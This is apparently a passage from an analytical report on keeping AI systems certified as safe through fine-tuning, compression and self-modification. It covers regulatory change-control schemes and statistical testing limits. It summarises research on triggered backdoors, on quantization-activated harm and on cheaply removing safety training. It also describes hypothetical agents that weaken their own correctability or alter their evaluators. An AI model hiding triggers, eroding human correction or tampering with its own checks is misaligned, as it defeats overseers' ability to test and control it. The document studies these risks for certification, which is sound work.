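Without a proof, a vendor cannot assume that a small change to a safe model will leave it safe. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to a request for coding help with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, for example recommending violence or saying that AI should enslave humans. The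 original model gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6 per cent.

Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, and models fine-tuned on the same insecure code didn't either when the user had asked for it for a computer-security class. The flawed code alone therefore doesn't explain the misalignment, and the apparent intention behind it matters.

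In another version of the experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the request. The model then gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and almost never otherwise. It would have passed a test that omitted the trigger.

Other researchers have reproduced the effect with different data and models. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40 per cent of the resulting answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also reproduced the effect, and found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the model's behaviour. This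 is encouraging, but the repaired model is another new version that needs testing.

Even a careful vendor who would never train an office agent on sabotaged code can weaken its safety training with ordinary data, though the problem is milder. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues undid much of the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on widely used, harmless instruction data also made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, though to a lesser extent.

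Compression does not always preserve trustworthiness. In *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), Hong, Duan and colleagues tested three language models with five compression methods on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including privacy, fairness and resistance to attack. Quantization to 4 bits largely preserved the original models' results, and moderate quantization sometimes improved fairness. Quantization to 3 bits and pruning half the weights markedly reduced trustworthiness, and the reduction did not always show up in ordinary performance scores.

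An attacker can also exploit the difference between a model's full-precision and quantized versions. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained a model to misbehave and worked out the range of full-precision weights that would round to the same quantized model. They then trained the misbehaviour out of the full-precision version while keeping its weights within that range. The published model looked harmless but became harmful when users quantized it, so tests run before compression don't show that the compressed model is safe.

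These experiments show that the number of examples, the cost of training and the precision of the weights do not reliably predict how much behaviour will change, though they do not show that most small changes are dangerous. The vendor therefore has to test the altered version, including on tasks unrelated to the change.

### Fixing the tests in advance

The most developed scheme for such testing comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with an AI-enabled device. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission for each one. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) contains the current recommendations. The agency issued it on 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on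 PCCP* (2025).

A predetermined change control plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer plans to make. The modification protocol specifies how the manufacturer will develop, validate and release them. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks. The previous edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), divides the protocol into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. It also calls for traceability, so that a reader can see which procedures apply to each planned change.

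The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, which introduced the idea, illustrates the boundary with software that watches patients in intensive care and raises an alarm when they become unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the software to give fewer false alarms, provided it detects at least as many real emergencies. A retrained version that does both and passes the agreed tests can go into use without another review. Suppose retraining also enables the software to predict instability 15 minutes ahead, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this. The prediction is a new function outside the plan, so the FDA has to review it, even if it works well.

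In terms of the closure condition, the protocol is a membership test for C that the manufacturer applies after each change. It rejects candidates that fail, so the plan allows for unsuccessful retraining. But a bad candidate can also pass by luck, and this risk adds up over repeated attempts, as with the gate on proposed changes described earlier. A sound protocol therefore has to limit or account for the number of attempts and use test data that the developers have not used to choose between versions.

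Other regulators are adopting the idea. *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a post by the insurer Medmarc, reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has issued guidance on such plans for software. It is less clear how well the plans suit language models, which have many more possible uses than an alarm. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on regulating devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

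### European and nuclear rules on changes

The EU's AI Act also exempts planned changes from reassessment. It requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change made after a system goes on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose. For high-risk systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the initial assessment do not count as substantial.

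The main difference from the American scheme is who approves the plan. The FDA reviews it before authorising the device, whereas the AI Act allows providers of many high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to do the conformity assessment themselves. A company can therefore both write and approve its own list of permitted changes. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law the Commission proposed in November 2025, delays most high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

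Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company cannot find out how much the original used, the cut-off is a third of the legal threshold for the relevant type of model. For a model with systemic risk, the legal threshold is 10²⁵ operations, so the cut-off is about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

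Fine-tuning like that of Betley and colleagues falls far below this threshold. If each of their 6,000 examples contained 500 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), one pass through them would be 3 million tokens. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, the modification would be about a million times too small to reach the threshold. The rule sensibly spares thousands of small firms the duties of a model provider, but a modification below the threshold may still have invalidated the original safety evidence.

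Under the US nuclear rule 10 CFR 50.59, whether a change needs prior approval depends on its effects. A plant operator can make a change without prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission unless it alters the technical specifications in the licence or meets any of eight criteria. Four of these cover changes that more than minimally increase the frequency of accidents, the likelihood of equipment malfunctions, or the consequences of either. Two cover accidents of a new type and malfunctions with a new result. The other two cover changes to the design limits of the barriers that contain radioactive material, and departures from the approved methods of safety analysis. The operator must keep written evaluations and report a summary at least every two years.

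The industry guidance NEI 96-07 helps define "minimal". Among other conditions, a change may raise the calculated radiation dose from an accident by no more than 10 per cent of the gap between the current dose and the regulatory limit. If the dose is at 40 per cent of the limit, the first change may raise it to 46 per cent and the next to 51.4 per cent. Each change leaves at least nine-tenths of the remaining gap, so the calculated dose stays below the limit however many changes are made. This satisfies the closure condition, provided the calculations are right.

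Edison, the operator of the San Onofre plant in California, relied on this rule when it replaced the plant's steam generators between 2009 and 2011. In January 2012, a tube in one of the new generators leaked, and inspections found unexpected wear in many other tubes. The designers' computer model had underestimated how fast steam flowed past the tubes. Edison closed the plant permanently in 2013. A full licence review might have prevented this, but only if the reviewers had questioned that model.

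The nuclear method would be hard to apply to the office agent. If the agent fails once in 20,000 episodes and its limit is one in 10,000, then 10 per cent of the gap between those rates is one failure in 200,000. Nobody can calculate the effect of fine-tuning that precisely from the design, and detecting a rise that small by testing would take roughly ten million episodes with each version.

### Pre-approval or fresh review

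The best argument for pre-approving changes is that delay can also cause harm. If every update needs a new review, a vendor that discovers a flaw must either leave it in place until the regulator approves a fix or switch the system off. Vendors may also save up changes and submit them together, which makes it harder to tell which one caused a problem. Setting the tests in advance also prevents a vendor from choosing easier ones after seeing the results.

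Fresh review is more valuable when a change may have effects that the plan's designers did not foresee. A protocol for a coding agent would probably test whether the code works, but it might not include the unrelated questions that exposed the misalignment in GPT-4o. Independent reviewers can add new tests, including ones based on failures discovered since the plan was written. However, they may accept the same mistaken assumption as the designers, as happened at San Onofre.

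The two approaches suit different changes. The vendor of the office agent could reasonably get advance approval to move the system to an identical server, install the compressed version already on the certificate, or lower the number of records the agent may edit. Software or a simple inspection can confirm that each change stays within the stated limits. A new email tool should go to fresh review because it creates a kind of harm that the original evidence did not address. This reason resembles the nuclear criterion for accidents of a new type.

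Fine-tuning is the difficult case. The evidence supports pre-approving it only if the protocol repeats all the safety tests on the exact file that will run, adds tests on unrelated tasks, and keeps the previous version ready for a rollback. This takes nearly as much testing as recertification, so pre-approval mainly saves the vendor the wait for a regulator. The regulator can recover some of the lost scrutiny by auditing the results after release.

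## Systems that modify themselves

When a vendor fine-tunes the office agent, the vendor knows which file will replace the certified one and can test it before installing it. But the agent might instead propose its own changes. After handling archive records poorly for a week, it might add a line to its instructions, and a week later replace its lookup tool with one it wrote itself. The certificate would still describe the version the vendor tested, but the permitted transformations, T, would have to cover versions that nobody anticipated.

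*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes existing agents that keep the model's weights fixed and revise the software around it, including prompts, memory, tools and control code. Later runs load each accepted revision, and their results shape the next proposed revision, so one change can influence every later one. One method of revising this software raised the score of GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, from 30 to 78 per cent on a spreadsheet benchmark.

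A change can also do damage that tests of current behaviour don't reveal. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) gives the example of a learner that responds to both task rewards and human corrections. If it edits its own learning rule so that corrections carry less and less weight, it may still do its job well, and people may discover the problem only when they try to correct it. Wang and colleagues therefore want a self-modifying system to remain correctable after any sequence of permitted changes. For the office agent, this would add a second failure condition, which is that its behaviour stays the same after staff correct it.

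### Predicting whether safety survives a change

An ideal T would come with a test that takes a safe system and its next planned change and determines whether the result will be safe. Gumbau Mezquita proves that a closely related test is impossible. He represents self-modification as a fixed rule that turns any program into its successor, and his theorem has four conditions:

- A computer can apply the rule to any program, and always finishes doing so.
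- Programs that behave identically have successors that behave identically, even if their code differs.
- A program that never produces any output counts as unsafe, and so does its successor.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

Under these conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the change preserves its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status, which the silent program has and the safe program with an unsafe successor lacks.

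Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that no algorithm can decide whether the successor will be safe even when we know that the current program is. This doesn't follow from the theorem. In his example, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the change removes its answers to all inputs except zero. No algorithm can decide in general whether this change alters a program's safety status, because none can decide which programs were safe before it. But if we know that a program was safe, we also know that its successor is unsafe.

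The stronger conclusion holds for some other changes. Suppose a program counts as safe if it finishes the first task on its list, and the change removes that task. The program's safety then depends on whether it finishes what was the second task. We can't infer that from its finishing the first, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a program will finish a given task.

Because of the second condition, the theorem also doesn't cover agents that edit their own code. Two such agents may behave identically but have different code, so their successors may behave differently.

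Designers have two ways around the problem. The first is to restrict the system to a small, fixed set of changes, none of which turns a safe system into an unsafe one. The fourth condition then fails, and T satisfies the closure condition, as with Melo and colleagues' approved operations. But the system then cannot make any improvement outside the set.

Alternatively, the system can halt after each change and resume only when a verifier has checked the new version. The verifier then examines one existing system instead of predicting what an arbitrary system will become. Such a check is possible in principle for a finite system, but in the worst case it takes impractically long.

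### The uncertified period

If the new version starts work before the check is finished, it runs without a certificate for at least as long as the check takes. If recertifying the office agent takes two weeks, the new version will handle about 2,800 episodes during the check, at 200 a day. If the agent also changes itself every day, each version is replaced long before its check ends, so the firm never runs a certified version, even if every check eventually succeeds.

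The office can stay open during the two weeks the vendor needs to check the successor by continuing to use the certified version, so that only the self-modification stops. This requires that the agent be unable to install its own successor. The old version must also still be safe to use, which it may not be if the change was meant to fix a security flaw.

A finite set of tests cannot make the check infallible. Gumbau Mezquita considers a verifier that tests finitely many inputs at each stage and approves any version that handles them correctly. He constructs a sequence of self-modifications in which every version passes but fails on some input outside the tests. A system can therefore pass at every stage without ever having been safe. The construction uses advance knowledge of the tests, so it does not show that ordinary self-modification would go this way.

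### A budget for errors

A gate that accepts or rejects changes on such evidence will sometimes be wrong, and the risk grows with each accepted change, as in the earlier example of a gate with a 1 per cent error rate. Even if each accepted change has a 0.001 chance of being unsafe, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is unsafe is about 63 per cent after 1,000 changes (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and above 99 per cent after 5,000.

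The designers can keep the total risk bounded by making the gate stricter at each step. Let the probability of an error at step n be at most

δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²).

Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, these limits add up to δ over infinitely many steps, so the probability of ever making an error is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, the gate's error probability is limited to 0.03 at the first step, 0.0003 at the tenth and 0.00000003 at the thousandth.

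A gate could keep the total risk finite by rejecting every change. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* therefore requires both a finite total risk and an infinite sum of the probabilities of accepting a safe change, so that the system never stops changing.

Its main impossibility result concerns gates that classify each change from measured features, when safe and unsafe changes overlap in those features. Let δₙ now be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change at step n, and aₙ the probability that it accepts a safe one. Then

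aₙ ≤ K × δₙ^β

for constants K and β, with β below 1. Suppose δₙ shrinks like 1/nᵖ, with p above 1. If the safe and unsafe distributions are not too far apart, we can choose β close enough to 1 for the right-hand side to have a finite sum as well. On average, the gate then accepts only finitely many safe changes, however long it runs. The schedule above has p = 2, so the result applies to it.

For example, suppose the gate accepts or rejects each change based on a single score. The scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves with the same spread, and the average for safe changes is one standard deviation higher. Under the schedule with δ = 0.05, the best possible gate accepts 19 per cent of safe changes at the first step and about 0.02 per cent at the hundredth. Even if every proposal is safe, the gate accepts fewer than one change on average over an endless run.

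The impossibility result does not cover some schedules that decrease more slowly but still have a finite sum, such as 1/(n ln²n). Under one of these, a gate could in principle accept infinitely many safe changes, but very slowly. In the bell-curve example, if the probabilities of accepting an unsafe change can sum to at most 1 over a million steps, the best gate accepts about 87 safe changes on average, even if all million proposals are safe.

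### Verified regions around a safe system

A gate can satisfy both requirements if it accepts only changes that it can prove safe. Suppose somebody has shown that a robot's controller, with weights θ₀, avoids every obstacle on a list of test journeys. Let m be the smallest distance between the robot and an obstacle on any of them. If changing the weights by a distance d moves the robot's path by at most L × d, the robot stays clear of the obstacles for all weights closer to θ₀ than

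r = m/L.

The gate only has to measure the distance from θ₀, as in the earlier calculation for changes to a network's last layer. It never accepts an unsafe change and can accept any number of safe ones.

However, the requirement of unlimited useful change counts accepted changes and does not measure progress. A system can change itself a million times inside the region and still be within r of where it started. To go further, its developers have to choose a new centre, check that it is safe, and calculate a new region. If the safety check can be wrong, they need an error budget again.

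Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, tested both approaches on a 240-parameter controller that steers a simulated robot around three obstacles. All eighteen classifier-based gates failed, including two that had labelled every training example correctly. A verified region accepted 500 out of 500 proposed changes without an error. This comparison favours the region, because its changes were about 30 times smaller than those the classifiers judged, and it accepted none when the changes were as large as theirs.

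A region is only as reliable as its value of L, and only some of the values have proofs:

| System | Adjustable parameters | Basis for L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot controllers | 84 to 17,408 | Proved bounds | Every sampled change inside the region was safe |
| Simulated arm, ten regions in sequence | 496 | Estimated | No unsafe change accepted in five runs |
| The same arm, with obstacles | 496 | Estimated | One run in five accepted 6 unsafe changes in 400 checks |
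| Qwen2.5-7B language model | 1,261,568 | Estimated | No violation found with 10 test prompts; not safe at the end with 50 |

The proofs permit only very small changes to a controller. For the largest controller, the proved region has a radius of 0.00003, while an estimate from sampled changes gives 0.024, more than 750 times as large. To estimate L, Scrivens measures the effects of sampled changes and multiplies the largest measured effect by a safety factor. The samples may miss a direction in which a small change has a much larger effect. The obstacle experiment produced six unsafe changes, so at least one of the method's assumptions was false in that run. Even the proved results apply only to the listed journeys.

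The experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, shows how much depends on the original safety check, since a verified region can preserve only what that check established. Of the 200 training steps, 158 stayed inside a verified region. The other 42 required a new check with ten hostile prompts. The model passed every time, but ten prompts are a very weak test. When Scrivens repeated the run with 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 checks, and the final version did not count as safe.

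### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are rarely available for a trained network, so in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2026) accept statistical evidence instead.

The procedure freezes a proposed version and reserves part of an error budget δ before anyone sees the test results. It then compares the proposed version with the current one on newly drawn examples, and installs the proposed version only if the evidence of improvement is strong enough for the reserved share. A rejected proposal uses up its share too. If each test is valid given everything that happened before it, the probability of ever installing a change that brings no improvement is at most δ.

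Unlike a classifier with a fixed set of features, this gate can collect more examples as the standard tightens. A sufficient number is

(2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²,

where μ is the improvement in the average score, α is the reserved share of the budget, and β is the acceptable chance of missing the improvement. (This β has nothing to do with the exponent above.) For an improvement of 5 percentage points and β = 0.1, the schedule with δ = 0.05 requires about 9,200 examples for the first change and 25,800 for the thousandth. The error limit is a million times stricter, but the test needs less than three times as much data.

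Another form of the impossibility holds when evidence is capped. Wu and colleagues prove that if each attempt can use at most a fixed number of fresh win-or-lose results, a system with a finite error budget of this kind accepts only finitely many changes.

Small improvements also take far more data to verify. Halving the office agent's failure rate from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000 lowers it by only 0.00005, and the formula gives about nine billion episodes for a difference that small. A test designed for rare events would need several hundred thousand, which would still take the office years to collect.

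In one experiment, the system adjusted a method of numerical integration over 40 rounds. When it installed every change that looked good in a quick screening, 76.5 per cent of 2,000 runs included at least one change that brought no improvement. With the error budget, no run did. The error budget also raised the share of problems solved at the end from 75.8 to 77.7 per cent, but it required almost nine times as many evaluations. A simpler rule, which allowed each test a 5 per cent error rate and had no overall budget, also made no errors and performed equally well with fewer evaluations.

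In simulations with random gains and losses, the budget reduced the share of runs with an error from 3–4 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent. Nearly all the errors it prevented involved changes with no effect. It also caused the system to reject useful changes more often, and final performance was lower.

Wu and colleagues also trained an image classifier. The gate accepted one change, which raised accuracy on held-out images from 65.4 to 77.4 per cent. It rejected a second change, which had scored 0.4 points higher in development but did no better than the current version on 25,000 new draws. The simpler rule would also have rejected it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that one run with two attempts cannot show how often the system would err over a long period, and they treat an earlier run of 40 proposals as exploratory only.

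The guarantee also covers only the average score, so it does not limit rare catastrophes. A change that helps the office agent handle more requests correctly but occasionally makes it delete a customer's record can still count as an improvement. The guarantee holds only if the system cannot alter the evaluator, the access to test data, the statistical test or the record of the budget. T must exclude all changes to these components, or the system could approve its own changes.

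Wei and colleagues derive a similar rule for agents that revise their own prompts and tools. It requires fresh test tasks in every round, because an agent that has learned from earlier results may have adapted to the old ones. With five candidates per round, 100 rounds and a 5 per cent error budget, the rule requires about 7,400 fresh tasks per round to accept an observed gain of just over five points. The office takes more than five weeks to receive that many requests.

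They also warn that permitted losses add up, as small differences between compressed versions do. If fifty revisions each make archive work 0.1 percentage points worse, the total loss is five points, even if the average over all departments improves every time.

### A waiting period for frontier models

AI companies face a version of this problem when they use each model to help build the next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes a general pause but calls for legislation that includes a speed limit on this process. Under the central proposal, quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), a company that developed a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend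 it. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and that this could grow over time.

As a policy, the wait resembles halting a system to check it after each change. This comparison is the report's own, since Amodei presents the wait as a speed limit. The resemblance is incomplete because a waiting period ends on a set date, while recertification ends when the new version passes. Amodei separately proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block a model. If the law made the end of the wait depend on the results of those assessments and tests, the wait would work much more like recertification.

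Critics have mostly judged the wait by how much delay it would cause. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The delay is short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. Lifland expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and recommends a longer wait. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they are not independent. Häggström dismisses Anthropic's 14 days as inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

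If the purpose is to check the new model, continuing research with the old one is less of a weakness. The office does the same when it keeps using the certified agent during recertification. It matters more whether evaluators can finish in 60 to 90 days and what counts as a "significantly" more capable model. Lifland's estimate generously assumes that every incremental improvement triggers the wait. If small improvements don't, a company could make a long series of them without ever triggering it. To prevent this, a regulator would have to compare each model with the last one that completed the wait, not with its immediate predecessor.

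## The tolerated failure probability: units, evidence and the limits of testing

The tolerated failure probability, ε, determines how much evidence a guarantee needs, and so largely determines whether evaluators can check a new model within 60 to 90 days. A few hundred tests can show that an agent fails less than once in 100 episodes, but the tests needed to show that it fails less than once in a billion may be too expensive for anyone to run. A value of ε means little without a unit of exposure, such as per episode.

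### Per call, per hour, per year

Suppose the office agent fails exactly as often as its limit allows. It handles 200 episodes in an eight-hour day and makes 20 tool calls in each.

| Unit of exposure | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Tool call | 1 in 200,000 |
| Episode | 1 in 10,000 |
| Hour of operation | 1 in 400 |
| Year | About 7 failures |

All four rows describe the same agent, although the first sounds much safer than the last. The contrast is greater for a popular chatbot. At a billion conversations a day, one failure per million conversations means 1,000 failures a day. In a smaller example from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), a model that answers a million queries a day, with a one-in-a-million chance of harm each time, produces one harmful answer a day on average.

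*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that the best unit depends on how the system can do harm. A rate per hour suits software that continuously controls something dangerous. An emergency shutdown system for a reactor acts only when something else has gone wrong, so it needs a probability of failure per demand. If the reactor needs it once a year and it fails on one demand in 100, it fails once a century on average, but the chance that it fails in any given emergency is still 1 in 100. For flight controls, a rate per flight may be better than a rate per hour, because most of the danger comes at take-off and landing.

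Testers who try individual inputs also have to convert the limit to a probability per input. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a program that may fail with probability at most 10⁻⁹ in ten hours. At ten inputs a second, it processes 360,000 inputs in that time, so the limit per input is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

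Suppose testers run n independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. For every p above ε, that chance is below (1 − ε)ⁿ. The testers therefore choose n large enough that

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ α, which requires about ln(1/α)/ε trials.

For 95 per cent confidence, α is 0.05 and ln 20 is about 3, so testers need about 3/ε trials without a failure. For 99 per cent confidence, the number rises to about 4.6/ε. At 95 per cent confidence, testing the office agent against its limit of one failure in 10,000 episodes requires about 30,000 episodes without a failure, or 150 days of the office's work.

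The confidence level, 1 − α, describes the strength of the evidence, while ε describes how often the system may fail. Raising confidence from 95 to 99 per cent takes only about 50 per cent more trials, but making ε ten times smaller takes ten times as many. A vendor can therefore make a weak claim sound impressive with relatively few extra trials by raising the confidence level.

At a 95 per cent confidence level, a system whose failure rate is above the limit has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. This does not mean that a system that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being safe. Suppose vendors submit 100 agents, of which 90 are just over the limit and 10 never fail. All 10 good agents pass, along with an average of between four and five bad ones, so nearly a third of the certified agents exceed the limit.

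The test can also fail systems that meet the limit. An agent that fails once in 20,000 episodes is well within the limit, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 episodes without a failure. To pass 95 per cent of the time, it would have to fail less than once in about 585,000 episodes. The testers can instead plan to allow one failure, which increases the required test length to about 47,400 episodes. They must decide this before starting, because extending a test whenever it goes badly makes the stated confidence level wrong.

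The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Thirty thousand rewordings of 300 requests provide much less evidence than 30,000 separate requests.

### The aviation figure and *Bounding the Black Box*

Aviation's failure limit for the most critical functions is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. At 99 per cent confidence, the zero-failure rule requires about 4.6 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying about 3,300 hours a year, would take almost 1,400 years to fly that many hours.

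Levy and Perl borrow this figure in *Bounding the Black Box* (April 2026), their statistical certification scheme. Their δ corresponds to ε here, and their ε to part of the operating envelope, E. They propose certifying a system for a limit of 10⁻⁹ at 99 per cent confidence. They note that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size in advance, but they do not give the number.

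Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of n independent values between 0 and 1. The chance that the true average exceeds the observed one by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). Even if the observed average is zero, t can be no larger than 10⁻⁹ here, so

n = ln(100)/(2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸.

This is 500 million times as many trials as the zero-failure rule requires. The inequality requires so many because it allows for values that vary as widely as possible, whereas almost every trial gives zero when failures are rare. At a thousand images a second, the zero-failure rule's 4.6 billion trials would take 53 days, and the inequality's 2.3 × 10¹⁸ would take 73 million years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative and may lead developers to abandon models that are safe enough.

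The paper's example, an emergency braking system, also has mismatched units. The limit is per hour of operation, but the procedure estimates the chance of misreading a disturbed image. If the camera takes ten images a second and one misreading counts as a failure, the limit per image is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Even under the zero-failure rule, testing at a thousand images a second would then take more than 5,000 years. A real braking system would usually have to misread several images in a row before it failed, which relaxes the limit, but someone would have to show by how much.

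A third problem is that the scheme estimates the failure probability from a fitted curve instead of counting failures. Its RoMA tool disturbs an image many times and each time records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong label. It fits a bell curve to these scores, rescaling them first if necessary, and uses the curve to calculate the chance of a score high enough to count as a failure. A chance of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a score six standard deviations above the mean. A thousand samples rarely include a score more than four standard deviations above it, so a statistical test of the curve's shape cannot check the curve as far out as six.

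Levy and Perl report that RoMA came within 0.17 percentage points of the exact figure in one comparison, even though the scores did not follow a bell curve. An error of that size is acceptable for many purposes, but it is 1.7 million times the limit they propose. They also warn that random sampling may miss a narrow region of inputs where the network fails badly. Their braking example is a proof of concept and uses no data from a real system. The scheme seems usable for limits such as one in 100, for which Hoeffding's inequality requires about 23,000 samples, but it cannot show that a system meets the aviation figure.

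### Why testing cannot establish ultra-high reliability

Engineers knew about this difficulty long before anyone wanted to certify neural networks. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated the expected time to the first failure of a system that just meets a failure probability limit of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission. It is more than a million years with one copy on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure is also too few for a precise estimate of the failure probability.

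Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the wait enough. Engineers use reliability growth models to predict a program's failure rate from the times between earlier failures. Butler and Finelli fitted one to a program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed its first few bugs. On that trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Testing first finds the faults that cause failures most often, so later faults take longer to find and removing them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

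Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what a failure-free record should lead us to expect. If we start with no opinion about a program and it runs for t hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next t hours. Anyone who concludes from a thousand failure-free hours that the program will probably last a million must have believed roughly that beforehand. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability by statistical testing.

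This argument is weaker in one respect for software agents, because a vendor can run thousands of copies at once on a simulated database. If an episode costs one cent, 4.6 billion episodes cost $46 million, which a large AI company could afford. Butler and Finelli allow for a similar exception when a system receives only one input a day but testers can try one every tenth of a second, which cuts the expected wait to 1.3 years.

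But the simulated requests must then match real ones closely enough to reveal failures that occur once in a billion episodes, and something has to judge every result. If an automatic checker misses half of all failures, the upper limit that a clean run supports for the failure probability only doubles, which is tolerable. The more serious danger is that the checker may miss the rarest failures in particular.

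### Proof, redundancy and prior evidence

Formal proof avoids the need to wait for failures. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that formal verification is practical only if engineers design the system to suit it. Littlewood and Strigini object that a proof may contain mistakes and that it concerns a formal description of the system, not the system in its real surroundings. They expected the first problem to shrink as tools improved, but in 1993 they could name no kind of software for which proof gave practically complete assurance. The machine-checked proof described earlier, about an agent's interface, suggests that such cases now exist, though only under assumptions about everything outside the interface.

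Proof is much less promising for the model itself. Bensalem and colleagues note that engineers can sometimes argue that a conventional program is possibly perfect, meaning it may contain no faults. They doubt this argument can work for a machine-learning model in a real application, because such a model has no full specification and testers find failures in it too easily.

Redundancy, such as having several teams write separate versions of a program, has the same weakness as stacked monitors. The versions do not fail independently, because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

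Testers also cannot show that failures are independent by watching for joint failures. If each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours, independent failures would coincide about once in ten billion hours. Suppose they actually coincide once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no coincidence, so the testers could easily conclude that the system was about a thousand times safer than it is.

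Strong evidence from before the test is more useful. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) assumes that some doubt about any safety claim is inevitable and that experts will have to judge how much. Suppose an expert is 99 per cent sure that an agent never fails, but has no idea how it behaves if that belief is wrong. In the worst case, the agent would then always fail, so its chance of failing in the next episode is 1 per cent.

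Testing soon rules out that case. If the agent does fail, with probability p per episode, the chance of n clean episodes followed by a failure is p(1 − p)ⁿ, which never exceeds about 1/(2.7n). After 10,000 clean episodes, the overall chance of failure in the next one is therefore at most about 0.01/27,000, or one in 2.7 million. The zero-failure rule alone would support only about one in 3,300 from the same test. (The figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is an average that includes the expert's doubt and the second is a limit at 95 per cent confidence.)

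Almost all of the improvement comes from the expert's initial 99 per cent confidence in perfection, which is hard to justify. One possible basis is a good record with the same development method. If we begin with no opinion about a method and its first n products all meet their targets, Littlewood and Strigini put the next product's chance of meeting its target at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 99 per cent takes 98 successes in a row, and somebody would have to verify each of them. No expert could honestly start with that much confidence in the perfection of a language model, which everybody expects to fail sometimes.

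### Estimating rare failures in language models

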